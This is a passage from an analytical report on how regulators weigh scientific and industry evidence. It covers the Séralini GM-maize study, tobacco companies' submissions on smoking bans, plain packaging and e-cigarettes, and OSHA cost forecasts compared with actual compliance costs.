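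But each group had only ten rats of each sex, so a single extra death changed the death rate by ten percentage points. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops tumours by the age of two. *GMOs in animal agriculture* contrasts the design with a Japanese trial that followed recommended practice and had 50 animals per group. It also criticises comparing 180 treated rats with only 20 untreated ones. If the ten untreated females happened to live unusually long, all nine treated groups of females would have looked worse.

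EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* reports that EFSA and six EU countries assessed the paper separately and found serious defects. The journal retracted it in November 2013. According to Morin (2013), the editor had found no fraud. The journal's statement, quoted in Food Engineering's *GMO study retracted*, called the results "inconclusive" but "not incorrect".

*Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, by Séralini and colleagues, points out that Monsanto's own safety test also used blood from only ten rats per group. That is a fair criticism of Monsanto's 90-day test, but it does not make ten rats per group enough for a two-year study of tumours.

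Another team later ran a trial with 50 rats of each sex per group, five times as many as Séralini had used. Among males that ate the most Roundup-treated maize, 27 died, compared with 18 of the untreated males. Among females on the same diet, 17 died, compared with 24 of the untreated females. The researchers called their paper *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. Even with the larger groups, someone who saw only the results for males might have reached a different conclusion.

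A grader who checked only relevance, peer review, date and independence would have rated Séralini's paper highly and missed its main weakness, because finding it required reading the methods and some knowledge of rats.

### Whether independence should count as quality

In 1998 the Society of Toxicology adopted the principle that people should judge research on its scientific merit, whoever paid for it. McCarty and colleagues cite this with approval. A grading scheme that treats independence as a mark of quality conflicts with this principle, because a company's study loses marks before anyone reads it. A finding under such a scheme that industry evidence is worse therefore follows partly from the scheme's definition of quality.

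Researchers can avoid this by scoring the other criteria separately. Evans-Reeves and colleagues list independence under quality, but in their statistical comparison they used it only to divide the documents into two groups. The industry-connected group did worse on publication route and contained more opinion. But it did much better on relevance, with 32 of its 35 documents dealing with packaging, compared with 9 of the 38 independent ones. Industry evidence could not have scored higher on any criterion if the researchers had simply marked it down for its source.

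The criteria still overlap somewhat. A company that commissions a report for a consultation has a deadline and little reason to spend months getting it into a journal, so publication route partly reflects who paid. Coders who know the sponsor may also grade a document more harshly, and a high agreement rate will not reveal this if they share a prejudice. Removing names before grading would help.

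The Klimisch scores favour industry in a similar way. Tyl writes that large guideline studies of reproduction are very expensive and that manufacturers or governments typically pay for them. A university laboratory with a modest grant will struggle to reach the top category, however good its experiment is.

### What regulators ask for

OSHA's 2013 request for funding disclosures on silica was voluntary. Evans-Reeves and colleagues want disclosure to be compulsory for tobacco companies. Governments would not have to consider evidence if a company had not disclosed its ties to the source, which would give companies a strong reason to do so. But an agency might then ignore a correct result, and in the United States it would risk having its rule overturned in court.

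In 2018 the EPA proposed that the data behind the most important studies for a rule should be publicly available. The final version, published in January 2021, was milder. It told the agency to give more weight to studies if outsiders could obtain enough data to check how harm varied with dose, and it allowed restricted access to confidential records. That month a federal court in Montana ruled that the EPA had been wrong to put the rule into effect immediately. On 1 February the court struck down the rule at the request of the EPA, which was by then under a new administration.

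The atrazine case is a good argument for requiring a study's underlying data, since the panel could not have corrected the error without them. An agency that lacks the data has to trust that the researchers analysed them properly. The requirement would also hold academics to a standard that companies already meet when they submit GLP studies.

The main objection is that the burden falls unevenly. Studies of human health often depend on a promise of confidentiality, which animal tests don't need. Harvard researchers who linked air pollution to earlier deaths in six American cities had promised confidentiality to more than 8,000 adults. If the EPA had to set their study aside, it would lose some of its most direct evidence about people but could still use a company's animal tests.

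A study can be checked without publishing its data in full. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle manufacturers fund jointly, arranged for an outside team to reanalyse the Harvard data in confidence, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. But reanalysis cannot make up for a badly designed experiment. Myers and colleagues put more trust in replication, in which a different laboratory repeats the experiment.

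President Trump returned to the issue in May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It directs agencies to rely on science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent and free of conflicts of interest. They must also publish the data and models behind influential scientific information where the law permits. The order does not require them to exclude every study with confidential data. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies published their own plans that summer.

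The effect of these standards depends on who applies them. The order makes the head of each agency, or a senior appointee chosen by the head, responsible for handling alleged violations. An official who disliked a study's result could reject the study because its data were confidential, yet accept a more convenient study with the same defect. McCarty and colleagues recommend that agencies decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence before assessing the studies, publish their reasons, and apply the weights consistently. Outsiders could then see when an agency had made an exception.

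## Submissions compared document by document: tobacco, alcohol and food

In late 1993 Maryland's workplace safety board proposed to ban smoking in almost every enclosed workplace in the state. Opponents of the ban sent the board 380 publications and supporters sent 164. Montini and colleagues later compared all 544.

More than half of the publications were journal articles, and most of those came from peer-reviewed journals, so an official could not have dismissed the opponents' material as pamphlets. But the opponents' articles appeared in journals with a lower median impact factor, 1.66 compared with 2.78 for the supporters' articles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Supporters also submitted proportionally more government reports and fewer conference proceedings.

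It is less clear whether the gap reflects quality. Both medians are typical of specialist journals, and citation habits differ between fields. Opponents talked more about ventilation and building design, and engineering journals tend to have lower impact factors than medical ones, so the lower median could reflect either weaker articles or less-cited subjects.

### Who spoke in Maryland and Washington

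In *Science in regulatory policy making*, Bero, Montini and colleagues (2001) coded the letters and hearing testimony on Maryland's ban and on a narrower one, covering offices, that Washington State was preparing. Maryland's regulators received 188 comments and testimonies for the ban and 157 against, although opponents had sent more than twice as many publications as supporters. Washington's regulators received 141 for and 52 against.

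People with a declared tie to the tobacco industry accounted for 55 of the 157 opposing contributions in Maryland and 9 of the 52 in Washington. Small businesses and business associations supplied much of the rest, and the industry probably encouraged some of them. Mangurian and Bero (2000), in *Lessons learned from the tobacco industry's efforts*, found from internal documents that the industry wanted more businesses at public hearings and more discussion of economics there. Still, a restaurant owner could fear losing customers without any prompting from the industry.

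The tobacco industry's efforts to recruit commenters sometimes backfired. A lawyer for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked Robert Glenn of the Maryland Industrial Hygiene Council to submit a comment. Glenn submitted one urging the state to prohibit smoking at work.

Only 39% of the 751 arguments that Bero and colleagues counted relied on research. Both sides spent more time on issues such as rights and costs. When they argued about science, supporters mostly cited the amount of evidence, while opponents criticized individual studies, for example for using questionnaires to estimate people's exposure to smoke instead of measuring it. Opponents made scientific arguments significantly more often than supporters in Washington, but there was no clear difference in Maryland.

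Supporters rarely used the published answers to these criticisms. Bero and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought the science was settled and saw no need to restate it. Even if they were right about the science, regulators had to work out the answers themselves. The regulators also had a great deal to read, since Philip Morris alone had sent the two states more than 40 binders of duplicate material, 15,429 pages in all.

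The hearings helped a little in clarifying whether cited papers had been peer-reviewed. A Maryland regulator asked this about two papers mentioned by an engineer testifying for the Tobacco Institute. The engineer replied that both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, then corrected himself and said they were in peer-reviewed conference proceedings, where reviewing can be less rigorous.

A physicist disputed the argument that good ventilation would make a ban unnecessary. The physicist estimated that at the recommended rate of 20 cubic feet of air per person per minute, the risk of dying from lung cancer would be about one in a thousand. Reducing that risk to one in a million would take at least 10,000 cubic feet, which Bero and colleagues liken to creating a tornado in the room.

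Some opponents asked Maryland to wait for OSHA to issue a federal rule on indoor air. OSHA was meanwhile hearing about a study of smoke exposure in 16 cities, which *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines. Maryland went ahead with its own rule in July 1994, though the legislature later exempted bars and restaurants. Businesses, trade associations and tobacco companies persuaded a lower court to halt the rule. According to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of legislation and court decisions, Maryland's Court of Appeals overruled that decision and found that the state had enough scientific evidence of harm to justify the rule.

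Health groups may have weakened their case by leaving the science to their opponents. Apollonio and Bero (2009), in *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, studied six state workplace smoking laws and found that laws were stronger where testimony included more discussion of scientific evidence. With only six states, the causation could easily be reversed, since a legislature that already wanted a strong law might invite more scientists.

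### California's 1,586 references

The imbalance was much greater when California assessed the health risks of second-hand smoke. *Evaluating Public Commentary and Scientific Evidence* (Schotland and Bero, 2002) reports that critics wrote 36 of the 44 comments, and 30 of those 36 came from people or groups affiliated with the tobacco industry. The critics cited 1,526 references, while the supporters cited 60.

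Apart from their length, the two lists looked rather alike. Journal articles made up 67% of the critics' references and 65% of the supporters'. The critics' articles again came from journals with lower impact factors (2.6 compared with 3.6), but the supporters cited only 39 articles, and the statistical evidence was weaker than in Maryland (p = 0.03).

California changed the assessment in response to four of the 29 comments on the chapters about breathing problems, cancer and heart disease, for instance by adding references or reanalysing data. Most of the comments came from critics, so some of the criticism was probably useful.

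The 60 references do not represent the health side's whole case. Supporters of the assessment could rely on the evidence it already contained and had little reason to resubmit it. Schotland and Bero add that the parties may have had different opportunities to take part at other stages.

### Four companies against the plain pack

Standardised packaging, usually called plain packaging, removes logos, colours and other brand imagery from cigarette packs but keeps the brand name and the health warnings. Before the UK consulted on the idea in 2012, the Department of Health commissioned a review of the research. The reviewers, led by Crawford Moodie, found 37 studies and concluded that there was strong evidence that plain packs were less appealing and made the warnings more prominent. No country had introduced the policy yet, so none of the studies could measure whether it reduced smoking.

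The department received 668,433 responses, of which 2,444 were detailed. Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International (JTI), Philip Morris and British American Tobacco (BAT), the four largest tobacco companies in the UK, sent 1,521 pages between them. Their main responses took up 328 pages, and the other 1,193 were supplementary material.

Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence*, listed every research report and article that the companies cited, leaving out press coverage, legal rulings and opinion. They found 143 documents, 77 of which the companies used to support their claim that plain packs would not work. Only 17 of the 77 were about plain packs. Of those 17, 14 were connected to the tobacco industry and none had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

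Much of the remaining evidence was respectable research on other subjects. Of the 51 documents that did not deal with tobacco packaging, 47 had no apparent industry connection and 30 came from peer-reviewed journals. Many examined why teenagers start smoking but did not address the role of packs. Only 12% of the 77 documents dealt with packaging and were also independent or peer-reviewed.

Hatchard and colleagues offer two explanations for the off-topic research. British policy required officials to consider alternatives to regulation, which gave companies a reason to submit evidence about other influences on smoking. The companies may also have hoped that citing good journals would make their submissions more credible. Both explanations are plausible, and the first does not assume that the companies acted in bad faith.

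The researchers then compared the 17 documents on plain packs with the 37 studies in the department's review. None of the 37 had industry ties, and 21 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. All 37 were about plain packs, but this comparison is uninformative because Moodie's team had searched for studies on that subject. The difference in peer review is more informative, although 16 of the review's studies had not been published in such journals either. A fairer test would have compared the companies' submissions with those of health charities.

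### Checking the quotations

Counting documents does not show whether a company has described them accurately. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, checked parts of the BAT and JTI submissions against the original sources. They counted 28 misleading uses of sources in 15 pages of BAT's submission and 13 in 26 pages of JTI's.

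BAT cited a survey of people's reasons for quitting smoking and pointed out that none of the main reasons involved packaging, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer. BAT also cited an eye-tracking experiment to argue that plain packs might make smokers pay less attention to health warnings. In that experiment, plain packs had no effect on daily smokers, while non-smokers and light smokers paid more attention to the warnings.

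JTI quoted the department's review as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed", but left out the rest of the sentence, which said that the findings tended to support the idea that people saw plain packs as a likely deterrent to smoking.

Some of the examples are less damning. BAT quoted an FDA estimate that the effect of graphic warnings on American smoking rates was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". The quotation came from page 230 of a 231-page document, and BAT omitted the FDA's conclusion that the warnings would reduce smoking. But the FDA meant what it wrote, because it had very little data and could not rule out that the warnings would have no effect. An honest opponent of the warnings might have quoted the same words and included the conclusion. One researcher did most of the coding, so another team would probably get somewhat different totals.

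The checking took an experienced researcher 26 working days for 105 pages, or about four pages a day. Ulucanlar and colleagues calculated that half of the 1,521 pages would take 190 working days at that rate, or about eight and a half months.

That is a reasonable estimate for tracing citations and coding arguments line by line, but an official would not need to do all of that on every page. Five officials could also share the 190 days and finish in under eight weeks. But they would have had more than 2,400 other detailed responses to consider. The department took 11 months to publish its report on the consultation, and Hatchard and colleagues suspect that the size of the companies' submissions contributed to the delay.

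### The companies' case against the review

Some of the companies' criticism deserved an answer. BAT and JTI wanted evidence about actual smoking behaviour, but the studies in the review measured things such as whether people liked the packs and noticed the warnings.

Ulucanlar and colleagues reply that nobody could supply such evidence until some country had tried the policy, so a government that insisted on it could never be the first to adopt the policy. One of the industry's experts described the ideal study as an experiment that randomly assigned whole cities to plain or branded packs for a long time, but people travel between cities and would have seen both kinds of pack.

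Australia introduced plain packs in December 2012, and in July 2013 the British government decided to wait for the Australian results. The companies' request for behavioural evidence was more reasonable once such evidence was expected, but one of the submissions had already warned that differences between markets might make Australia a poor guide.

JTI's experts examined 23 of the review's 37 studies and judged all 23 unreliable. Moodie's team had rated 21 of them as medium quality and two as high. Ulucanlar and colleagues examined two of these critiques in detail, both by Devinney, a business professor. He objected that the scores in one study depended on which packs participants were comparing, but they had rated the packs one at a time. He also complained that the researchers had arbitrarily reduced a five-point scale to two categories, but they had run the analysis both ways and found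 the same pattern.

Devinney overlooked a real weakness in the other study. Its unequal sample sizes had made it harder to detect an effect. Ulucanlar and colleagues had asked the original researchers, who were hardly neutral, to comment on the critiques. But a reader can check in the original paper whether people rated packs one at a time.

JTI also complained that the review was "simply a narrative study". The reviewers had described the pattern across the studies without combining the results into a single estimate, as a *meta-analysis* does. They had considered doing one but decided that the studies were too different. In late 2013 the government announced another examination of the evidence, led by Sir Cyril Chantler. He had two academic groups check the review, and both thought it was of a high standard.

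In *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs*, Melendez-Torres, Thomas and colleagues (2018) later tried the meta-analysis on one of the review's questions, whether plain packs were less attractive. Nineteen studies had addressed it, but only seven, with 5,365 participants, reported results the team could combine. On average, people rated plain packs 0.59 standard deviations below branded ones, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 0.71. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average plain-pack rating was lower than about 72% of branded-pack ratings.

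So JTI was right that the reviewers could have produced a number for at least part of the evidence, but that number supported the reviewers' conclusion. The check was not fully independent, because two members of the new team, James Thomas and Alison O'Mara-Eves, had also worked on the original review. Melendez-Torres and colleagues also had to leave out 12 of the 19 studies. The companies' main objection still stood, because smokers can find a pack ugly without giving up smoking.

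### Opinion and relevance as odds ratios

Evans-Reeves and colleagues graded 74 documents about the companies' other predictions, which concerned economic damage and smuggling. Researchers could later compare these predictions with what happened in Australia. The table gives the counts for the 35 industry-connected and 38 independent documents, and omits one that the researchers could not classify.

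| Type of document | Industry-connected | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 23 | 9 |
| Research, facts and figures, or strategy | 12 | 29 |
| About tobacco packaging | 32 | 9 |
| Not about tobacco packaging | 3 | 29 |

An *odds ratio* expresses the difference between the two groups as one number. The odds of being opinion were 23 to 12, or 1.92, among the industry-connected documents and 9 to 29, or 0.31, among the independent ones. Dividing 1.92 by 0.31 gives an odds ratio of about 6. For relevance, the odds were 32 to 3, or 10.7, among the industry-connected documents and again 9 to 29 among the independent ones, which gives a ratio of about 34, this time in industry's favour.

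Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. Industry-connected documents were 2.8 times as likely as the others to be opinion (66% compared with 24%) and 3.9 times as likely to be about packaging (91% compared with 24%). Because there were few documents, the direction of each difference is much more certain than its size. A standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio at roughly 2 to 17 for opinion and 8 to 140 for packaging.

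The first ratio supports the usual complaint about industry evidence. When the companies cited sources with ties to the industry, they mostly cited those sources' opinions. Many of these sources were retailers' groups, business associations and packaging firms.

The second ratio is not a sign of quality. Most of the documents linking packaging to smuggling or lost sales came from people with industry ties. Only two of the 38 independent documents had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and neither was about packaging. That doesn't prove the predictions wrong, because academics had had no real example of the policy to study. But officials had the most reason to check the companies' most relevant evidence.

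Both ratios are based on documents that tobacco companies chose to cite, including the independent ones, so neither ratio compares the companies' evidence with what health organisations submitted.

An official would have struggled to sort the documents this way without doing the same investigation. The companies disclosed their connection in only three of the 35 cases, and in two of those JTI had written the document itself. Philip Morris cited a survey in which nearly 70% of the police officers who responded expected plain packs to increase smuggling, but did not mention that it had commissioned the survey. The seven research reports the companies had commissioned contained funding statements, but an official would have had to open each report to find them.

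### The companies' experts in the High Court

Parliament approved plain packaging in March 2015, and the four companies challenged the regulations in court. By then they had commissioned more expert reports, including statistical analyses of what had happened in Australia. In May 2016, in *British American Tobacco and others v Department of Health*, Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge on every ground. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision later that year.

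Green found that much of the companies' expert evidence did not meet ordinary research standards. The experts had generally not submitted their work for peer review. They had given little attention to the companies' internal documents or to the international research that contradicted them, and others could not verify some of their results. He held that the government was entitled to give the evidence limited weight.

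His criticisms resemble those of the Bath researchers who had studied the 2012 submissions, but most of the reports he assessed were newer and written for the litigation. He also had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, which it could have done even if plain packs later had little effect.

### Both sides' submissions on e-cigarettes

In 2020, New Zealand's parliament considered a bill to regulate e-cigarettes, which shops had been selling with few restrictions for nearly two years. Hardie, McCool and Freeman (2022), in *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, compared the sources cited in 21 industry submissions with those cited in 36 submissions from health organisations. The British packaging studies did not include such a comparison.

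Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the industry's sources (43 of 116) and 64% of the health organisations' (222 of 348), an odds ratio of about 3. The industry was also more likely to cite sources with a tobacco industry connection (15.5% compared with 4.3%). These differences are much smaller than the one in Britain, where none of the companies' 17 documents on plain packs had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

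Industry-connected sources were also peer-reviewed more often than the British studies might suggest. Of the 18 that companies cited, 11 were peer-reviewed. On the health side, a single organisation supplied 10 of the 15 industry-connected sources. However, the researchers left out supplementary documents, and in the British case such documents made up more than three-quarters of the companies' pages. The New Zealand figures may therefore miss some of the industry's weaker or better material.

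The two sides often cited the same research and drew opposite conclusions. Hardie and colleagues looked at three popular sources on teenage vaping. All three industry organisations that cited them argued that few teenagers vaped or that vaping was replacing smoking. Fourteen of the 18 health organisations warned that many teenagers were vaping or that youth smoking was rising, but the other four agreed with the industry. A scheme that grades sources by peer review and independence would give both arguments the same mark. Part of the disagreement was over whether to prioritise adult smokers trying to quit or teenagers who might start vaping.

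The argument over flavours did involve selective citation. The two industry organisations that cited the most popular sources on flavours relied on one industry-funded study and another from 2013, even though a recent New Zealand study and two systematic reviews were available.

*A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* reports a similar problem in 2022. Philip Morris cited a 2018 school survey in which 2% of 13-year-olds and 3% of 15-year-olds vaped regularly, although vaping had since grown substantially and newer data existed. A grader who checked only whether the source was genuine would have missed the problem. The researchers examined ten responses from organisations with tobacco ties and did not check how up to date the health organisations' figures were.

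### Alcohol and food companies

*Industry use of evidence to influence alcohol policy* (McCambridge, Hawkins and Holden, 2013) examined alcohol industry submissions to a 2008 Scottish consultation that included proposals on pricing. It found that companies and trade bodies misrepresented strong evidence, promoted weak evidence, and predicted, with little support, that policies they disliked would cause harm. They also gave no good evidence for the alternatives they preferred. *Industry Actor Use of Research Evidence* (Stafford, Kypri and Pettigrew, 2020) reported similar problems in alcohol industry submissions to Australian consultations.

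*Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) assessed food industry responses to World Health Organization consultations on preventing chronic disease. It raised the same concerns about the quality of the evidence and how companies described it.

These studies are good evidence that the practices found in tobacco submissions also occur in other industries. They are weaker evidence that alcohol and food companies behave worse than their opponents, because the researchers did not check health groups' submissions in the same way.

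### The people doing the counting

Much of this research comes from two groups of colleagues. Lisa Bero co-wrote all the studies of American smoking restrictions described here, and Anna Gilmore co-wrote the food study and all three papers on the British packaging submissions. The packaging papers also draw on the same set of submissions, although Ulucanlar and colleagues analysed only those from BAT and JTI. The three papers should therefore count as one case, not as three separate confirmations.

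These researchers had no financial tie to the companies, but they cared about the outcome. The paper by Hatchard and colleagues disclosed that Cancer Research UK had funded the study and that Gilmore was an unpaid council member of the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. A second coder checked the documents without seeing the first coder's decisions, but the coders had to know who was behind each document to judge its independence.

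Anyone can open the 17 documents and see whether they are about plain packs, so a researcher's opinion of tobacco companies will not change that finding much. Deciding whether a quotation is misleading takes more judgement, so it would help if people outside tobacco control recounted the totals for BAT and JTI.

Tobacco is also an extreme case, because by the 1990s the research on smoking was heavily against the companies and they had few independent studies to cite in their defence. A company in a more open scientific dispute could cite good independent work without distorting it. The e-cigarette dispute was more open, and companies and health organisations sometimes cited the same papers.

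## Cost forecasts checked against what happened

Peer review and funding statements are indirect guides to whether evidence is right. A forecast of a rule's cost can be tested more directly, by comparing it with what companies later spent. If the forecast was accurate, it no longer matters who paid for it or where it was published.

Comparing forecast costs with actual spending still requires care. An agency may soften a rule after companies have forecast its cost, in which case the forecast and the spending relate to different rules. Companies also buy new equipment for their own reasons, so whoever makes the comparison has to decide how much of the spending to attribute to the rule.

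### The vinyl chloride hearing

Manufacturers use vinyl chloride gas to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that three of its workers had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. At the time, OSHA allowed up to 500 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride in workplace air. It cut the limit to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure, and in May it proposed a permanent limit of "no detectable level", which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

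Industry said this would be ruinous. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign website that collects such predictions, quotes a chemical manufacturers' association as saying in March that a limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry". At the hearings that summer, a witness from Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 job losses. Joseph Fath, a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible". *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reports that Fath expected that even reaching a level five times the proposed limit would take two to three years and at least $10 million.

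The largest figures were a loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article from August 1974, attributes them to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which the Society of the Plastics Industry had hired to estimate the effect of cutting off the supply of vinyl chloride. The firm used an input-output model, which traces what each industry buys from the others. It assumed that every PVC resin plant in the country would shut down immediately and that customers could replace very little of the plastic within a year.

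So the famous figures did not estimate the cost of meeting OSHA's limit. They were also typical of the method, which produces huge losses whenever many industries need a material and cannot replace it. In its *United States petrochemical industry impact analysis*, for example, Arthur D. Little calculated that a 15% fall in the output of organic chemicals could lead to the loss of 1.6 to 1.8 million jobs and $65–70 billion a year. The real dispute was over whether the PVC plants would have to close.

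A union leader called the job figures "blackmail". The Labor Department, which includes OSHA, also disagreed with the industry. In a draft study reported by the Wall Street Journal, the department said companies could make much of the improvement by correcting "poor housekeeping and inadequate maintenance", though some marginal firms might need federal loans.

### What the rule required and what it cost

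By the end of the hearings, OSHA had hired its own consultant, Foster D. Snell, to study feasibility and cost. Snell agreed with industry that PVC plants could not stay below 1 ppm with existing technology. In the final rule, *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), OSHA called all sides' feasibility projections "essentially conjectural". But OSHA knew that Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm that year.

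OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, and allowed up to 5 ppm averaged over 15 minutes. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, in *Was Environmental Protection Ever a Good Idea?* (2005), describe this as a slight retreat from the original proposal. OSHA also conceded that plants would not soon reach 1 ppm for every job. It therefore set no deadline for meeting the limit through engineering alone, and let employers use respirators where engineering fell short.

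The industry sued and lost. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a commentary published at the time in the Environmental Law Reporter, said the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether companies could comply, and warned that the decision might have serious economic effects.

Companies complied within 18 months. In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research body that served Congress, compared the forecasts with the results. Snell had forecast a total cost of around $1 billion, including new equipment, lost capacity and higher running costs. In a later survey, companies reported spending $228–278 million, about a quarter as much. The industry lost only a little production capacity.

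Most of the changes the companies made were expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation, redesigning reactors and automating some of the work. But nobody had foreseen the improved "stripping" process that came onto the market within a year of the rule. Some vinyl chloride never turns into plastic, and stripping removes it from the resin before it can escape into the air. The process worked well enough that the EPA based its own 1976 limits for PVC plants on it.

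A plant that fixed its leaks could also use the gas it saved. Fath had testified that the industry was losing 5% of its product because airtight connections were so hard to engineer. It is unclear how much of the cost of fixing leaks the saved gas offset.

The $1 billion cost forecast for the vinyl chloride standard came from OSHA's consultant, not from industry, though people often cite it as a case of industry exaggerating its costs fourfold. The Cry Wolf Project, for example, writes that industry adopted the standard at a quarter of the anticipated cost. Comparing the actual cost with Arthur D. Little's figure of $65–90 billion would be more misleading, because that figure is the value of the production that would be lost in a year if plants shut down, and they didn't.

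Industry also wrongly predicted that the plants would close, and companies met the 1 ppm limit in less time than Fath had allowed for reaching 5 ppm. However, his forecast was for a somewhat stricter proposal, and the final rule allowed a plant to comply partly by using respirators while its air still contained more than 1 ppm.

### Eight worker-safety rules

The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, including the one on vinyl chloride. In the table, each forecast and outcome is in the same year's dollars. The forecasts are OSHA's, except the one for vinyl chloride.

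| Rule and industry studied | Forecast | Outcome | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected, partly because of stripping |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile mills) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were modernising anyway |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters that recycle lead) | $150 million of investment | $20 million at most | Most plants did not meet the limit |
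| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Modestly more | Extra ventilation work, and many hospitals went beyond the rule |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Foundries switched to different resins |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41–69 million a year | Not measured | – |
| Power presses, 1988 | Costs of $49–77 million and savings of $182 million a year | Almost no costs or savings | Hardly anyone adopted the new equipment |
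| Platforms for work on tall buildings, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost | Developers put up fewer tall buildings |

Four of the eight rules cost less than forecast, but the lead rule did so because smelters gave workers respirators and protective clothing instead of rebuilding their plants. Its low cost is therefore not evidence that cleaning the air is cheap. In 1994, lead levels at most of the smelters still exceeded the old limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, four times the new limit of 50. OSHA had hoped for new smelting technology, but the only American smelter of its type to use the most promising process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

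The cotton dust rule is a better example of cheap compliance, though the saving is hard to attribute. Foreign competition was pushing American mills to replace old machinery, and the new machines also produced less dust. The $83 million is therefore an estimate of how much of the spending was due to the rule, and it depends on assumptions about what the mills would have bought anyway.

OSHA made two mistakes in forecasting the cost of its formaldehyde rule, and they partly cancelled out. It substantially underestimated the cost of better ventilation, but it also assumed that most foundries would need it. Most instead bought resins with less formaldehyde, which were already on sale when OSHA wrote the rule.

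The rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, is the only one that clearly cost more than OSHA expected. Part of the excess was voluntary. Many hospitals cut exposure well below the limit because they worried about the health effects of low doses and about lawsuits. Others had to spend more on ventilation than OSHA had forecast.

OSHA's 1988 power press rule was forecast to save $182 million a year, but the savings never came. The rule let factories use a sensor to start a press, which had improved productivity and safety in Western Europe. It also required an independent body to certify each installation, and nobody wanted the job because a certifier could face ruinous lawsuits after an accident. OSHA's contractor had done the analysis in the early 1980s, and OTA thought an update closer to 1988 would have revealed the problem.

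These comparisons test OSHA's forecasts far more than industry's. Industry's forecasts in the sample are mostly warnings about closures, and those were inaccurate. Few if any grain facilities closed because of the dust rule, despite the industry's warnings. OTA found no evidence that the formaldehyde rule had closed more than a few foundries, although the number of foundries fell quickly in the late 1980s.

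### How far the pattern extends

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) studied a larger sample of more than two dozen rules, including some of OTA's cases, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. Most of the forecasts again came from agencies, and forecasts of total cost were again more often too high than too low. One important reason was that rules often achieved less than planned, as with lead. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were much more evenly split between too high and too low for ordinary EPA and OSHA rules.

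The economist R. David Simpson (2014) objected that the after-the-fact evidence is too thin, and the choice of cases too selective, to show that regulators generally overestimate costs. OTA's sample supports his objection. OTA included vinyl chloride and cotton dust because good case studies already existed, which researchers had written because the disputes were famous. It picked lead, formaldehyde and grain dust partly because they were controversial. It chose only the power press and platform rules more or less at random, and OSHA had been too optimistic about both.

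To get better samples, agencies would have to check their forecasts routinely. OTA was surprised at how little anyone knew about the effects of OSHA's rules after more than twenty years of argument over their costs. It also acknowledged that such research takes time and money and depends on companies agreeing to share their figures.

### Slower sales and more smuggling

The tobacco companies' forecasts about plain packaging test industry more directly, because the companies made or adopted them. Evans-Reeves and colleagues record that Imperial Tobacco cited two reports by the consultancy Deloitte, which suggested that each sale would take 15 to 45 seconds longer because staff would struggle to find the right pack when all of them looked alike. JTI agreed with two professors it had commissioned that plain packs would "worsen the illicit trade in tobacco products".

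The first forecast can be tested by timing purchases. Wakefield, Bayly and Scollo did this in small Australian shops and found that service slowed briefly when the new packs arrived, then returned to roughly its earlier speed. The smuggling forecast is harder to test because JTI's statement gave no amount or date, so a small increase many years later might seem to confirm it. Evans-Reeves and colleagues wrote in 2014 that early Australian evidence had "roundly refuted" both claims. That was fair for shop queues but somewhat early for smuggling, because plain packs had been in use in Australia for only two years.

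Australia's official review, published in 2016, concluded that plain packs had helped to reduce smoking, and the British government's later review also supported the policy. But smoking can fall while smuggling rises, so evidence of less smoking does not show whether smuggling increased.

Illicit tobacco has become a serious problem in Australia, but most of the growth came years after the country introduced plain packaging. It also followed a series of steep tax rises that gave smokers a much stronger reason to buy illegally. Britain adopted similar packs and has had no comparable increase. Plain packaging is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although it may have made a small contribution.

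### Bluffing or getting it wrong

A failed forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was lying. Snell was working for OSHA and had no obvious reason to help the plastics industry, yet it also thought 1 ppm was out of reach. Engineers find it harder to price a process that nobody has sold yet than equipment they already know.

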